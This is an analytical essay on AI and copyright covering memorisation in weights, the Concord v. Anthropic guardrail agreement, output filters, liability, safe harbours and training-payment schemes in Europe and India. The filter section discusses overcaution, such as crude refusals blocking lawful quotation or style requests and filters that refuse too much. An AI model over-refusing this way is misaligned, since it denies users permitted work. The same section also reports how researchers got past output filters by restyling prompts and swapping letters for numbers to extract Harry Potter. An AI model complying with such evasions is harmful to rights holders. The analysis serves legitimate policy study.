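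A model's weights should not count as a copy of passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract, as much of *The Da Vinci Code* would from Llama 3.1 70B. If they did, the copyright owner could sue over a statistical result. A functional test, based on whether the model reproduces a passage in normal use, is better here. But if judges count a company's filters as part of normal use, the same weights could be lawful on the company's servers and infringing once it publishes them. That may be right, because publication removes the filters, but a developer would need to test a model again before releasing its weights.

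How far an output filter protects a developer depends on whether the model's weights count as a copy. If they do, the developer can infringe even with a perfect filter. In London, Getty dropped its output claim once Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. In Munich, GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards dealt only with what users heard and left the memorised songs in the model.

### The guardrail agreement over song lyrics

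*Concord v. Anthropic* produced the most developed output rule between opposing parties in an American lawsuit. In October 2023 three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. In one of their examples, a user asked Claude for a song about the death of Buddy Holly and received lines from Don McLean's "American Pie", which the user had not mentioned.

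The publishers asked for an order that would stop both the output of their lyrics and further training on them. They settled the output part of the request in an agreement with Anthropic, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards and to apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change the safeguards as long as they don't become materially less effective.

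If lyrics get through anyway, the publishers can notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly. It must then either explain how and when it will fix the problem or state plainly that it won't, in which case the publishers can take the dispute back to Judge Lee. In March 2025 Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics because the publishers hadn't shown harm that money could not repair.

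The agreement sensibly relies on the publishers' knowledge of their songs and Anthropic's knowledge of its software, and neither side has to prove in advance which method works best. But it sets no maximum error rate, and the publishers have to find the failures themselves. Three large companies can pay people to test a chatbot, but a songwriter who owns her own lyrics probably can't, and she has no such agreement to rely on.

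### What filters catch and miss

The Buddy Holly example shows why a developer needs more than one safeguard. The developer could train Claude to refuse requests for lyrics, but that user hadn't asked for any. A filter that compares each answer with a collection of protected lyrics would have caught the lines before he saw them.

Like Content ID, this kind of matching protects only works that somebody has supplied. It also needs a minimum match length. A filter that ignores matches under 50 words will let a chorus through, while one that blocks every eight-word match will stop ordinary phrases and short quotations.

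Users can also get a copy past a filter by having the model alter it slightly. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues got round the filter in GitHub's coding assistant by changing the style of their prompts, so that the assistant produced code slightly different from the original. For *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Peter Henderson, Mark Lemley and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace certain letters with numbers and obtained long stretches of *Harry Potter*. Developers can improve their filters to catch such changes, but only the ones they have thought of.

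A close paraphrase is harder to filter. A chatbot could retell a novel sentence by sentence without repeating eight consecutive words from it, and the result might still infringe as an adaptation. A filter that compared meaning instead of wording might detect the retelling, but it would also tend to block plot summaries and reviews, most of which are lawful.

An image generator can reproduce a copyrighted character even when the prompt doesn't name it. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (2024), Luxi He and colleagues found that the words "videogame" and "plumber" were enough to make image generators draw Nintendo's Mario, so blocking his name would achieve little. A developer can check the finished picture with software trained to recognise him, though that software may also reject a lawful parody. Filters shouldn't try to catch style, because copyright doesn't protect it. A company that wants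 to avoid complaints may still block requests for a living author's style, which gives the author a protection that no legislature has granted.

Refusals can protect songs that aren't in the reference collection used for matching, because the request itself shows what the user wants. But a crude refusal would also turn away someone who wants the words of a folk song that is out of copyright, or a songwriter who has pasted in her own verse and wants help with a rhyme. The text alone doesn't show who owns it or what the user will do with it.

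Allowing lawful quotation requires a rule that software can apply. Germany already presumes that some short extracts in users' uploads are lawful, and a similar rule could let a chatbot quote a few lines when a user asks for criticism or analysis. As Google's limits on snippets suggest, the company running the chatbot could also count how much of one book a user has received over many requests. Otherwise, a user could request a whole novel one permitted paragraph at a time. Counting would reduce users' privacy, because the company would have to track what they read.

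Removing duplicates from the training data acts earlier, by reducing how much the model memorises. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models they trained without the duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Deduplication is especially valuable for models with published weights, because users can't switch it off as they can a filter.

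Removing duplicates from the training data won't stop a model from memorising the lyrics of "Atemlos". Fans quote different lines of a hit song on thousands of otherwise unrelated pages, and software that looks for identical documents or long identical passages will keep most of those pages. Removing duplicates also doesn't change a finished model unless the developer retrains it.

An indemnity changes who pays for infringing output but doesn't prevent it. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers who were sued over the output of its AI assistants and to pay any damages, provided they had left the built-in filters on and weren't trying to infringe. Other large developers made similar promises. These promises give sellers a financial reason to improve their filters and customers a reason to use them. An author gains a defendant who can pay, but she still has to discover the copy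 and sue. People who use a free chatbot usually have no such protection.

### When the user asks for the copy

American law may make it difficult to hold the company responsible. To infringe directly, a defendant normally has to do something more deliberate than run a machine that copies on a customer's command. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that cable subscribers who pressed a button to record programmes on the cable company's servers made the copies themselves. An AI company can argue the same about users who type prompts, and the Second Circuit's rulings are binding in the OpenAI lawsuits in New York.

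If that argument succeeded, the *Cox* ruling would usually prevent authors from suing the company for helping its users. Authors could still sue the users, but most users have little money and might have a good fair use defence. There would then be almost no liability for private copying through a chatbot.

The comparison with a recorder is poor, however, because a cable subscriber chooses a particular programme and the machine copies whatever the broadcaster sends. The user who asked about Buddy Holly did not choose "American Pie", which came from a model that Anthropic had trained. The Munich judges are more convincing on this point. Suno had argued that GEMA's prompts were complex and aimed at infringement, but the judges found them simple and open-ended and attributed the copying to the training data and the model's design, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*.

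A chatbot's operator should normally be liable for protected text that comes from the model or from pages the chatbot looks up, because only the operator can prevent it. A user who pastes in a chapter and asks for a clean copy has supplied the work herself and should be responsible for the copy. Users should also be responsible for what they do with the output, such as selling a lyric on a poster.

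Liability is hardest to settle when a determined user extracts a work by fine-tuning the model or trying hundreds of disguised prompts, because no company can stop everyone who does this. Szpunar's approach to chatbot answers would leave room for a defence, since it takes account of the provider's measures against infringement. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reads this as a signal to developers to stop their systems from reproducing articles. The approach also gives them an incentive to do so, because effective filtering could help their defence. The Munich rulings offer companies that filter much less protection, because the copy remains in the model's weights.

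### A safe harbour for developers who filter

Henderson and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider safe harbours for developers who use strong technical measures against infringing output. The idea resembles the 1998 safe harbour for hosts, except that hosts could wait for a complaint, whereas AI developers would have to act before anyone complained. In that respect it is closer to Article 17.

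Such a rule would give developers the certainty that fair use can't, and it would reward them for work that authors want done. But a developer could install a weak filter that stops only exact matches, ignore every paraphrase and use the statute as a defence when an author objects. Legislators would need to require independent tests of each new model that include near-exact text and common tricks for evading filters. The tests would also have to measure wrongful blocking, or companies would pass them by refusing too much.

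The protection could be partial, so that a developer that met the conditions would avoid statutory damages but still have to fix the problem and pay for any actual loss. An unlucky failure would cost it thousands of dollars instead of millions, and the author would not bear the loss alone. Authors should also be able to add their works to the reference collection for free, without first convincing a company to trust them, though the operator would need some way to catch false claims.

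In Germany, a safe harbour limited to output would be nearly useless while the Munich rulings stand, because the company would still infringe by storing the model. The safe harbour would also have to cover memorised copies, at least those that users can't readily extract. Developers who publish a model's weights can't ensure that its output is filtered, so they would instead have to carefully remove duplicates from the training data and test the model for extraction before release. Some models would fail these tests, and their developers would have to retrain them or keep the weights private. This is a heavy burden on open models, but without it a company could avoid the filtering duty by publishing the weights.

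### Regulating outputs alone

Some scholars think the law should focus less on training. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models*, 2026), Guido Westkamp argues that the debate about training necessarily depends on how long copies last, which reveals little about the interests at stake, namely economic substitution and personality rights.

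An output rule also avoids the problem that ended most of Getty's case, which is that Britain can't easily apply its copyright law to training in another country. It can regulate output shown to users in Britain, wherever the company trained the model. The company also doesn't have to find and pay millions of copyright owners before training. Biga adds that even the most liberal text and data mining laws leave authors their rights against infringing output.

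The objection to holding developers liable only for output is that a developer with a perfect filter would owe authors nothing, either for what their books added to its models or for market dilution. In *Concord*, the publishers won an agreement that protected against the display of their lyrics, but it gave them no payment for training.

Output rules can produce some income when a company wants to show the work itself. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes the display licence that Getty signed with OpenAI in June 2026. Such a licence suits a photograph agency because people want to see the actual picture. It is much less useful to a novelist whose book helped a model write better emails, because nobody asked to see the book's text.

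How serious the objection is depends on what copyright owners are owed. If authors have a claim only when someone reads or hears their work, an output rule protects them well enough and payment for training would be a subsidy. But if commercial developers should share the value they get from copying, they owe payment for training even when a filter keeps copied text out of the output. GEMA takes the second view and wants licence fees for both training and output, so it would still want a training fee if ChatGPT never reproduced a line of "Atemlos".

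## Paying for training: private deals, the European Parliament study and India's proposal

GEMA wants AI companies to pay for training, and some already do. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) estimated that the deals developers had signed with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors by September 2025 were worth at least $300 million. Most contracts are secret, and the few known prices already add up to more than that over the life of the contracts.

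| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, newspapers | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit, discussion site | Google | About $60 million a year |
| Wiley, academic publisher | Not disclosed | $44 million for two deals |
| HarperCollins, book publisher | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years |

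The prices are hard to compare because the deals cover different things. News Corp also lets ChatGPT display its articles, and Reddit sells a continuing supply of new posts, while HarperCollins licensed older non-fiction books for training only. HarperCollins let its authors refuse and gave those who agreed half of the $5,000. Wiley told its academic authors that they could not opt out. The users who wrote Reddit's posts receive nothing from Google's payments.

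Each of these sellers controls thousands of works. A contract for one novel takes a lawyer nearly as long as a contract for a whole catalogue, so a developer has little reason to approach a self-published novelist or a local news site. It can't approach the owner of an orphan work at all.

### Record companies and collecting societies

The three major record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The parties did not disclose the sums, and they announced licensed services for 2026. Udio stopped its users from downloading the songs they generated, and Suno said it would limit downloads to paying customers.

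The limits on downloads may be worth more to musicians than the fees. If users can't download a generated song from Udio, it can't take plays, and therefore royalties, from human musicians on Spotify. But nobody negotiated for musicians who release their own records, even if a generator had trained on their songs.

Collecting societies are trying to serve such owners. In September 2024 GEMA offered AI companies a licence for 30 per cent of their net income from generated music. A year later its Swedish counterpart, STIM, launched a collective licence, with the start-up Songfox as its first customer. STIM requires licensed companies to use software that estimates which songs influenced each output. The Copyright Clearance Center's corporate licences for text have covered some AI uses since July 2024, but only inside the customer's own business, so a developer can't use one to train a public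 chatbot.

A developer will buy one of these voluntary licences only if it thinks paying is better than relying on fair use or a mining exception. A start-up that needs musicians' goodwill may well pay, but a large developer that expects to win in court has much less reason to.

### Old works, new works and the value of AI

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, asks which rule would be best for society. He distinguishes existing works from new ones. Paying for a novel from 1990 can't produce more novels from 1990, so he argues that payment is useful only if it leads somebody to create something new. Many authors would reject this starting point because they think companies owe them for books already used.

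His model puts the value of AI to its keenest user at

*A* = *S* × *c*ᵍ × *f*ᵐ

Here *S* is the stock of works and *c* is the share of it that developers may use. Freshness, *f*, is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone stale, and it can't exceed 1. The exponents *g* and *m* set how much gaps and staleness matter. Peukert sets *g* to 2.88 and *m* to 0.5.

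Suppose developers can draw on 1,000 works and 1.5 per cent of them go stale each month, which is Peukert's assumption. Creators then need to produce 15 new works a month to replace them. If they produce 12, freshness is 0.8 and *A* falls by about 11 per cent. Total welfare, meaning the combined gains of users, AI companies and creators after costs, falls by 20 per cent because it depends on the square of *A*. When AI gets worse, some people stop using it and everyone else gains less from it.

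In the model, AI companies pay royalties as a percentage of their sales. After administrative costs, the money funds new works until freshness is back to 1. Raising the royalty beyond that point only raises prices and moves money from users to copyright owners.

Peukert compares four options: a plain exception, an exception with an opt-out like the EU's Article 4, a licensing market in which owners must agree first, and a statutory licence at a rate set by an independent authority.

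He took his figures for these options from several sources. Researchers offered Americans money to give up AI and estimated from their answers that users gain about $97 billion a year beyond what they pay. His figure for the fall in new works comes from the photography site Unsplash. After the site released pictures for commercial AI research, photographers whose pictures were included uploaded about 21 per cent less than expected, judging by the behaviour of the others. Among owners of images in the LAION dataset, about 2 per cent had opted out of training and 0.07 per cent had opted in.

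The results are in billions of dollars a year. Creators' income is what remains after they have paid for the extra new works.

| Option | Total welfare | Users | AI companies | Creators | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | −0.2 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | −3.8 |
| Exception | 79.8 | | | | |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | | | | |

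The statutory licence comes out $19 billion ahead of the plain exception because it funds the fifth of new works that would otherwise be missing. The opt-out comes last because it removes old works without paying for new ones. Gaps also reduce welfare sharply in the model. With *g* at 2.88, withdrawing 1 per cent of the works lowers total welfare by more than 5 per cent.

Users bear most of the cost. By the model's formulas, the statutory royalty roughly doubles the price of AI, but few people stop using it because competition had kept the price at about 1 per cent of what the most eager user would pay.

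### What would change the ranking

The statutory royalty that Peukert calls modest is modest only compared with what users gain. It takes roughly half of AI companies' sales, since they pay out about $2.4 billion, including administration costs, and keep $2.3 billion.

The comparison with the licensing market is less convincing than it looks. Peukert makes a good argument that a market leaves developers with too few works, because finding owners and bargaining with them is expensive, but the result in the table comes from the model's high royalties. Administration takes 10 per cent of royalties, so an administration cost of $3.8 billion means that owners charge about $38 billion, while AI companies keep $1.3 billion. Owners therefore take about 97 per cent of sales, whereas GEMA asks for 30 per cent of net income.

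Almost every owner would opt in at a royalty of 97 per cent, and by the study's formula 99 in 100 would do so even at 3 per cent. The market does badly in the model because it makes AI expensive, not because works are missing. If owners negotiated a royalty close to the statutory one, most of the $14.2 billion gap between the two options would disappear. The main argument for a statutory licence is that nobody can bargain with millions of owners, a cost the model barely includes.

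The royalty's advantage over a plain exception depends on two other assumptions, that AI needs new works and that creators produce fewer of them when they aren't paid. If either is wrong, the royalty raises prices without any benefit, and the exception is the better policy. New works matter for news, but probably much less for a model that has learned to write clear English from older books.

The evidence that creators cut back is consistent but comes only from stock image sites. Peukert cites four studies, three of which found a fall of about 20 per cent. None could establish why. Unsplash gives its pictures away, so photographers who stopped uploading may have been angry rather than short of money, and a royalty might not bring them back. Other evidence does suggest that pay matters to artists. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and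 better operas.

The cost of new works is even less certain. Peukert takes it from an estimate for music, equivalent to $1.64 a song in 2025, and sets the stock of works at 404, the same number he uses for the keenest user's willingness to pay in dollars. He warns that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, so the resulting $2.2 billion should not be read as an estimate of what creators need.

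The model also assumes that the royalties left after administrative costs pay for new works. A real collecting society would probably pay for old ones too, including books by authors who have died. The royalty might then have to be much higher to produce the same number of new books.

The best royalty could fall towards zero if a few AI companies dominate the market or if administration is expensive. When a few companies dominate, prices are already too high, so a royalty does more damage. Expensive administration means that users pay more without the extra money reaching creators. Peukert therefore recommends strong competition policy and automated payments alongside the licence.

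An authority would also make mistakes in setting the fee. Peukert advises it to err on the high side, since a fee that is too low leaves new works unfunded. His formulas imply that charging 70 per cent of sales instead of about half would cost society less than $1 billion a year, while charging 40 per cent would cost several billion. This advice is sound only if AI depends on new works as much as his model assumes, because otherwise a high fee would only tax users.

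The Parliament's legal affairs committee had requested the study, but it still rejected a flat-rate licence for developers.

### India's mandatory licence

On 8 December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed something close to Peukert's preferred option. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to arrange payment for the use of copyrighted works in AI.

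Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) describes how India's proposal would work. A developer could train on any work it had lawfully accessed, and the copyright owner could not refuse. The developer would owe nothing until it began to earn money from the system, and would then pay a percentage of the system's gross worldwide revenue every year. Companies that had already trained on copyrighted works would also owe royalties.

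A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and revise it every three years, and the courts could review it. The developer would pay a new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. The collective would use the developer's summary of its training data to divide the money between classes of work, such as books and music. One society for each class would then pay the owners.

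A novelist would receive money only if she had registered her book with the society for her class of work. If no such society existed, the central body would hold the money for three years and then transfer it to a welfare fund. Registration keeps costs down but disadvantages foreign authors, whose books developers could use even if the authors had never heard of the scheme. It may also conflict with the Berne Convention, under which authors' rights must not depend on formalities.

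According to LawChakra's *AI Training on Copyrighted Content Must Be Paid For*, most AI companies wanted a full exception for text and data mining, while the content industries unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee rejected both because it thought an exception would leave creators unpaid and voluntary licences would let owners hold out for excessive fees. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had one seat on the committee and dissented, according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis.

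The strongest complaint from the technology side is that the charge applies to worldwide revenue. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) argues that this would penalise Indian start-ups that sell abroad and might drive them to other countries. Also, if India and 49 other countries each took 2 per cent of a company's global revenue, the company would have nothing left. Charging only on sales in India would avoid this, and an Indian company could not escape the charge on those sales by moving to Singapore.

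Creators have reason to worry about the single collecting body because they could not sell training rights elsewhere on better terms. The Takshashila Institution also doubts that the money would reach them, citing an Indian labour welfare fund that had collected 52 billion rupees without paying it out. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, *AI and copyright one licence many problems*, argues instead for an exception with an opt-out for public material and commercial licences for private datasets. Indian authors would keep the right to refuse, but they would have the same difficulty as European authors in making an opt-out work.

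Open Future welcomes the shift from requiring permission to charging for commercial use. It objects that only copyright owners would be paid, because it thinks AI creates problems for many more people than copyright can help.

The proposal has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, and the government was expected to amend the Copyright Act after that. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 4 October that the paper was still not ready.

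A court has weakened the case for India's proposal. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. The judge also thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources.

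A blanket licence would address the judge's economic objection, which applies to individual licences. But his legal finding makes it harder to persuade developers to accept one, because they won't welcome a charge for something they may already do for free. ANI has appealed, and Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that the judge in effect imported American fair use into a statute that doesn't contain it.

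### Dividing the money

Samuelson doubts that collective licensing for AI training is feasible because many copyright owners are unknown, most payouts would be tiny, and the fees could keep small developers out of the market.

Suppose AI companies pay $300 million a year for ten million books. The $300 million is Peukert's minimum figure for all known deals combined. He puts the average overhead of European collecting societies at 10.1 per cent.

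| | Money left | Each book receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before costs | $300 million | $30.00 |
| After 10.1 per cent overhead | $269.7 million | $26.97 |
| After spending $20 a book on finding and paying owners instead | $100 million | $10.00 |
| After 10.1 per cent overhead, if owners register only two million books | $269.7 million | $134.85, or nothing if unregistered |

An author who splits the $26.97 equally with her publisher gets about $13.50. If finding and paying each owner cost more than $30, administration would use up the whole pool.

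Peukert's average of 10.1 per cent is probably too low for training payments. It covers 19 of the 163 societies he identified, mostly large ones in western Europe that already have their members' bank details. Paying for books would be harder. He cites research that found that about 13 per cent of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works, and that clearing the rights to a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it.

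Registration is the most practical answer, but it favours people who are good at paperwork. An equal split pays as much for a ten-page pamphlet as for a long novel. Payment by the word would correct that but would favour wordy writing, and payment by sales would send most of the money to people who are already rich. Owners might prefer payment according to how much each book influenced a model's answers, but software can only estimate this. India's committee would leave the decision to the people who know the works best, by letting each society choose between an equal share and one based on value.

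In 1909 the US Congress feared that one company would gain a monopoly over songs for player pianos, so it created a statutory licence for music. Once a songwriter has allowed one recording of a song, anyone else may record it for a set fee. Congress fixed the fee at two cents a copy and left it there until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. A panel of judges now sets the rates for five years at a time. For streaming, the main rate for songwriters and their publishers is about 15 per cent of a service's revenue. An AI licence would need similar regular reviews, or inflation would erode the fee until developers paid almost nothing, as they would under an unpaid exception.

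When a new American body began collecting streaming royalties for songwriters in 2021, music streaming services handed over $424 million that they had not been able to match to the people they owed. Matching payments for AI training could be harder, because those streams came from identifiable recordings, while a training dataset may contain a chapter with no title or author attached.

Tiny payouts are a smaller obstacle than Samuelson suggests, because a scheme doesn't have to pay everybody. Spotify pays nothing for a recording with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year and divides the money among the others. An AI licence could likewise set a minimum payment and spend the money left over on grants for writers, as Senftleben would do with his levy.

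Whether small developers are shut out depends mainly on how they pay. A fixed fee in advance favours companies like Google, while a start-up that pays a percentage of revenue owes nothing until it earns something. A statutory licence also gives the start-up access to the same works as its largest competitor. Private deals are therefore more likely than India's plan to shut small developers out, although a start-up would still have to document its training data under that plan.

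### When payment increases displacement

Even a well-run payment scheme might not protect the sales of the creators it pays. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that, like the stock photo site Shutterstock, sells creators' work alongside output from an AI trained on that work.

The model has two creators, one better than the other, and buyers with different tastes. The platform sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for generated ones. A buyer can choose an existing picture that roughly suits her or have the AI make one that suits her exactly. The platform can charge the full value of that exact match, so it generally prefers to sell her the generated picture.

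But the platform also needs the creators' work to train its AI. If the weaker photographer leaves, she takes her training data with her and the AI gets worse. Suppose she has to earn $1,000 a year to stay. If the platform pays nothing for training, all of that must come from sales of her pictures, so the platform keeps the price of human pictures low enough for her to go on selling them.

Once the platform has to share its AI revenue, she can earn the $1,000 from training payments, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of human pictures, and buyers move to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before. She stays on the platform as a supplier of training data but sells no pictures.

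Both photographers earn more in this case, and total welfare rises because buyers get pictures that suit them better. Buyers are worse off, however, because they pay more. As AI improves, the platform keeps raising the price of human pictures until the AI serves the whole market, although the photographers' income from training also grows. If the platform did not have to pay for training, it would not change the price of human pictures.

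In Peukert's model, by contrast, users gain from a statutory licence because royalties pay for works that would not otherwise exist. Luo and colleagues assume that creators would supply their work even without payment, so paying them does not improve the AI. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably varies by industry.

The result also depends on how easy the AI is to use and how the platform divides the money. If writing prompts takes a lot of effort, some buyers return to human-made pictures. The main version of the economic model splits AI revenue equally among creators. If the platform instead pays according to how much each creator's work improves the AI, a photographer whose pictures add little may not earn enough to stay.

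The mechanism would work differently for a novelist and a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't set the price of her books, so it can't drive readers away by raising it. She can't remove her novel from a model already trained on it, and withholding it from the next model would hardly affect that model. OpenAI therefore has no reason to protect her sales now, and paying her would not remove any protection.

The risk is more serious on a service that sells generated work alongside human work, such as a stock photo site or a streaming service with its own music generator. A photographer or musician who negotiates a share of AI revenue with such a service should also ask for a say over the price and placement of her own work.
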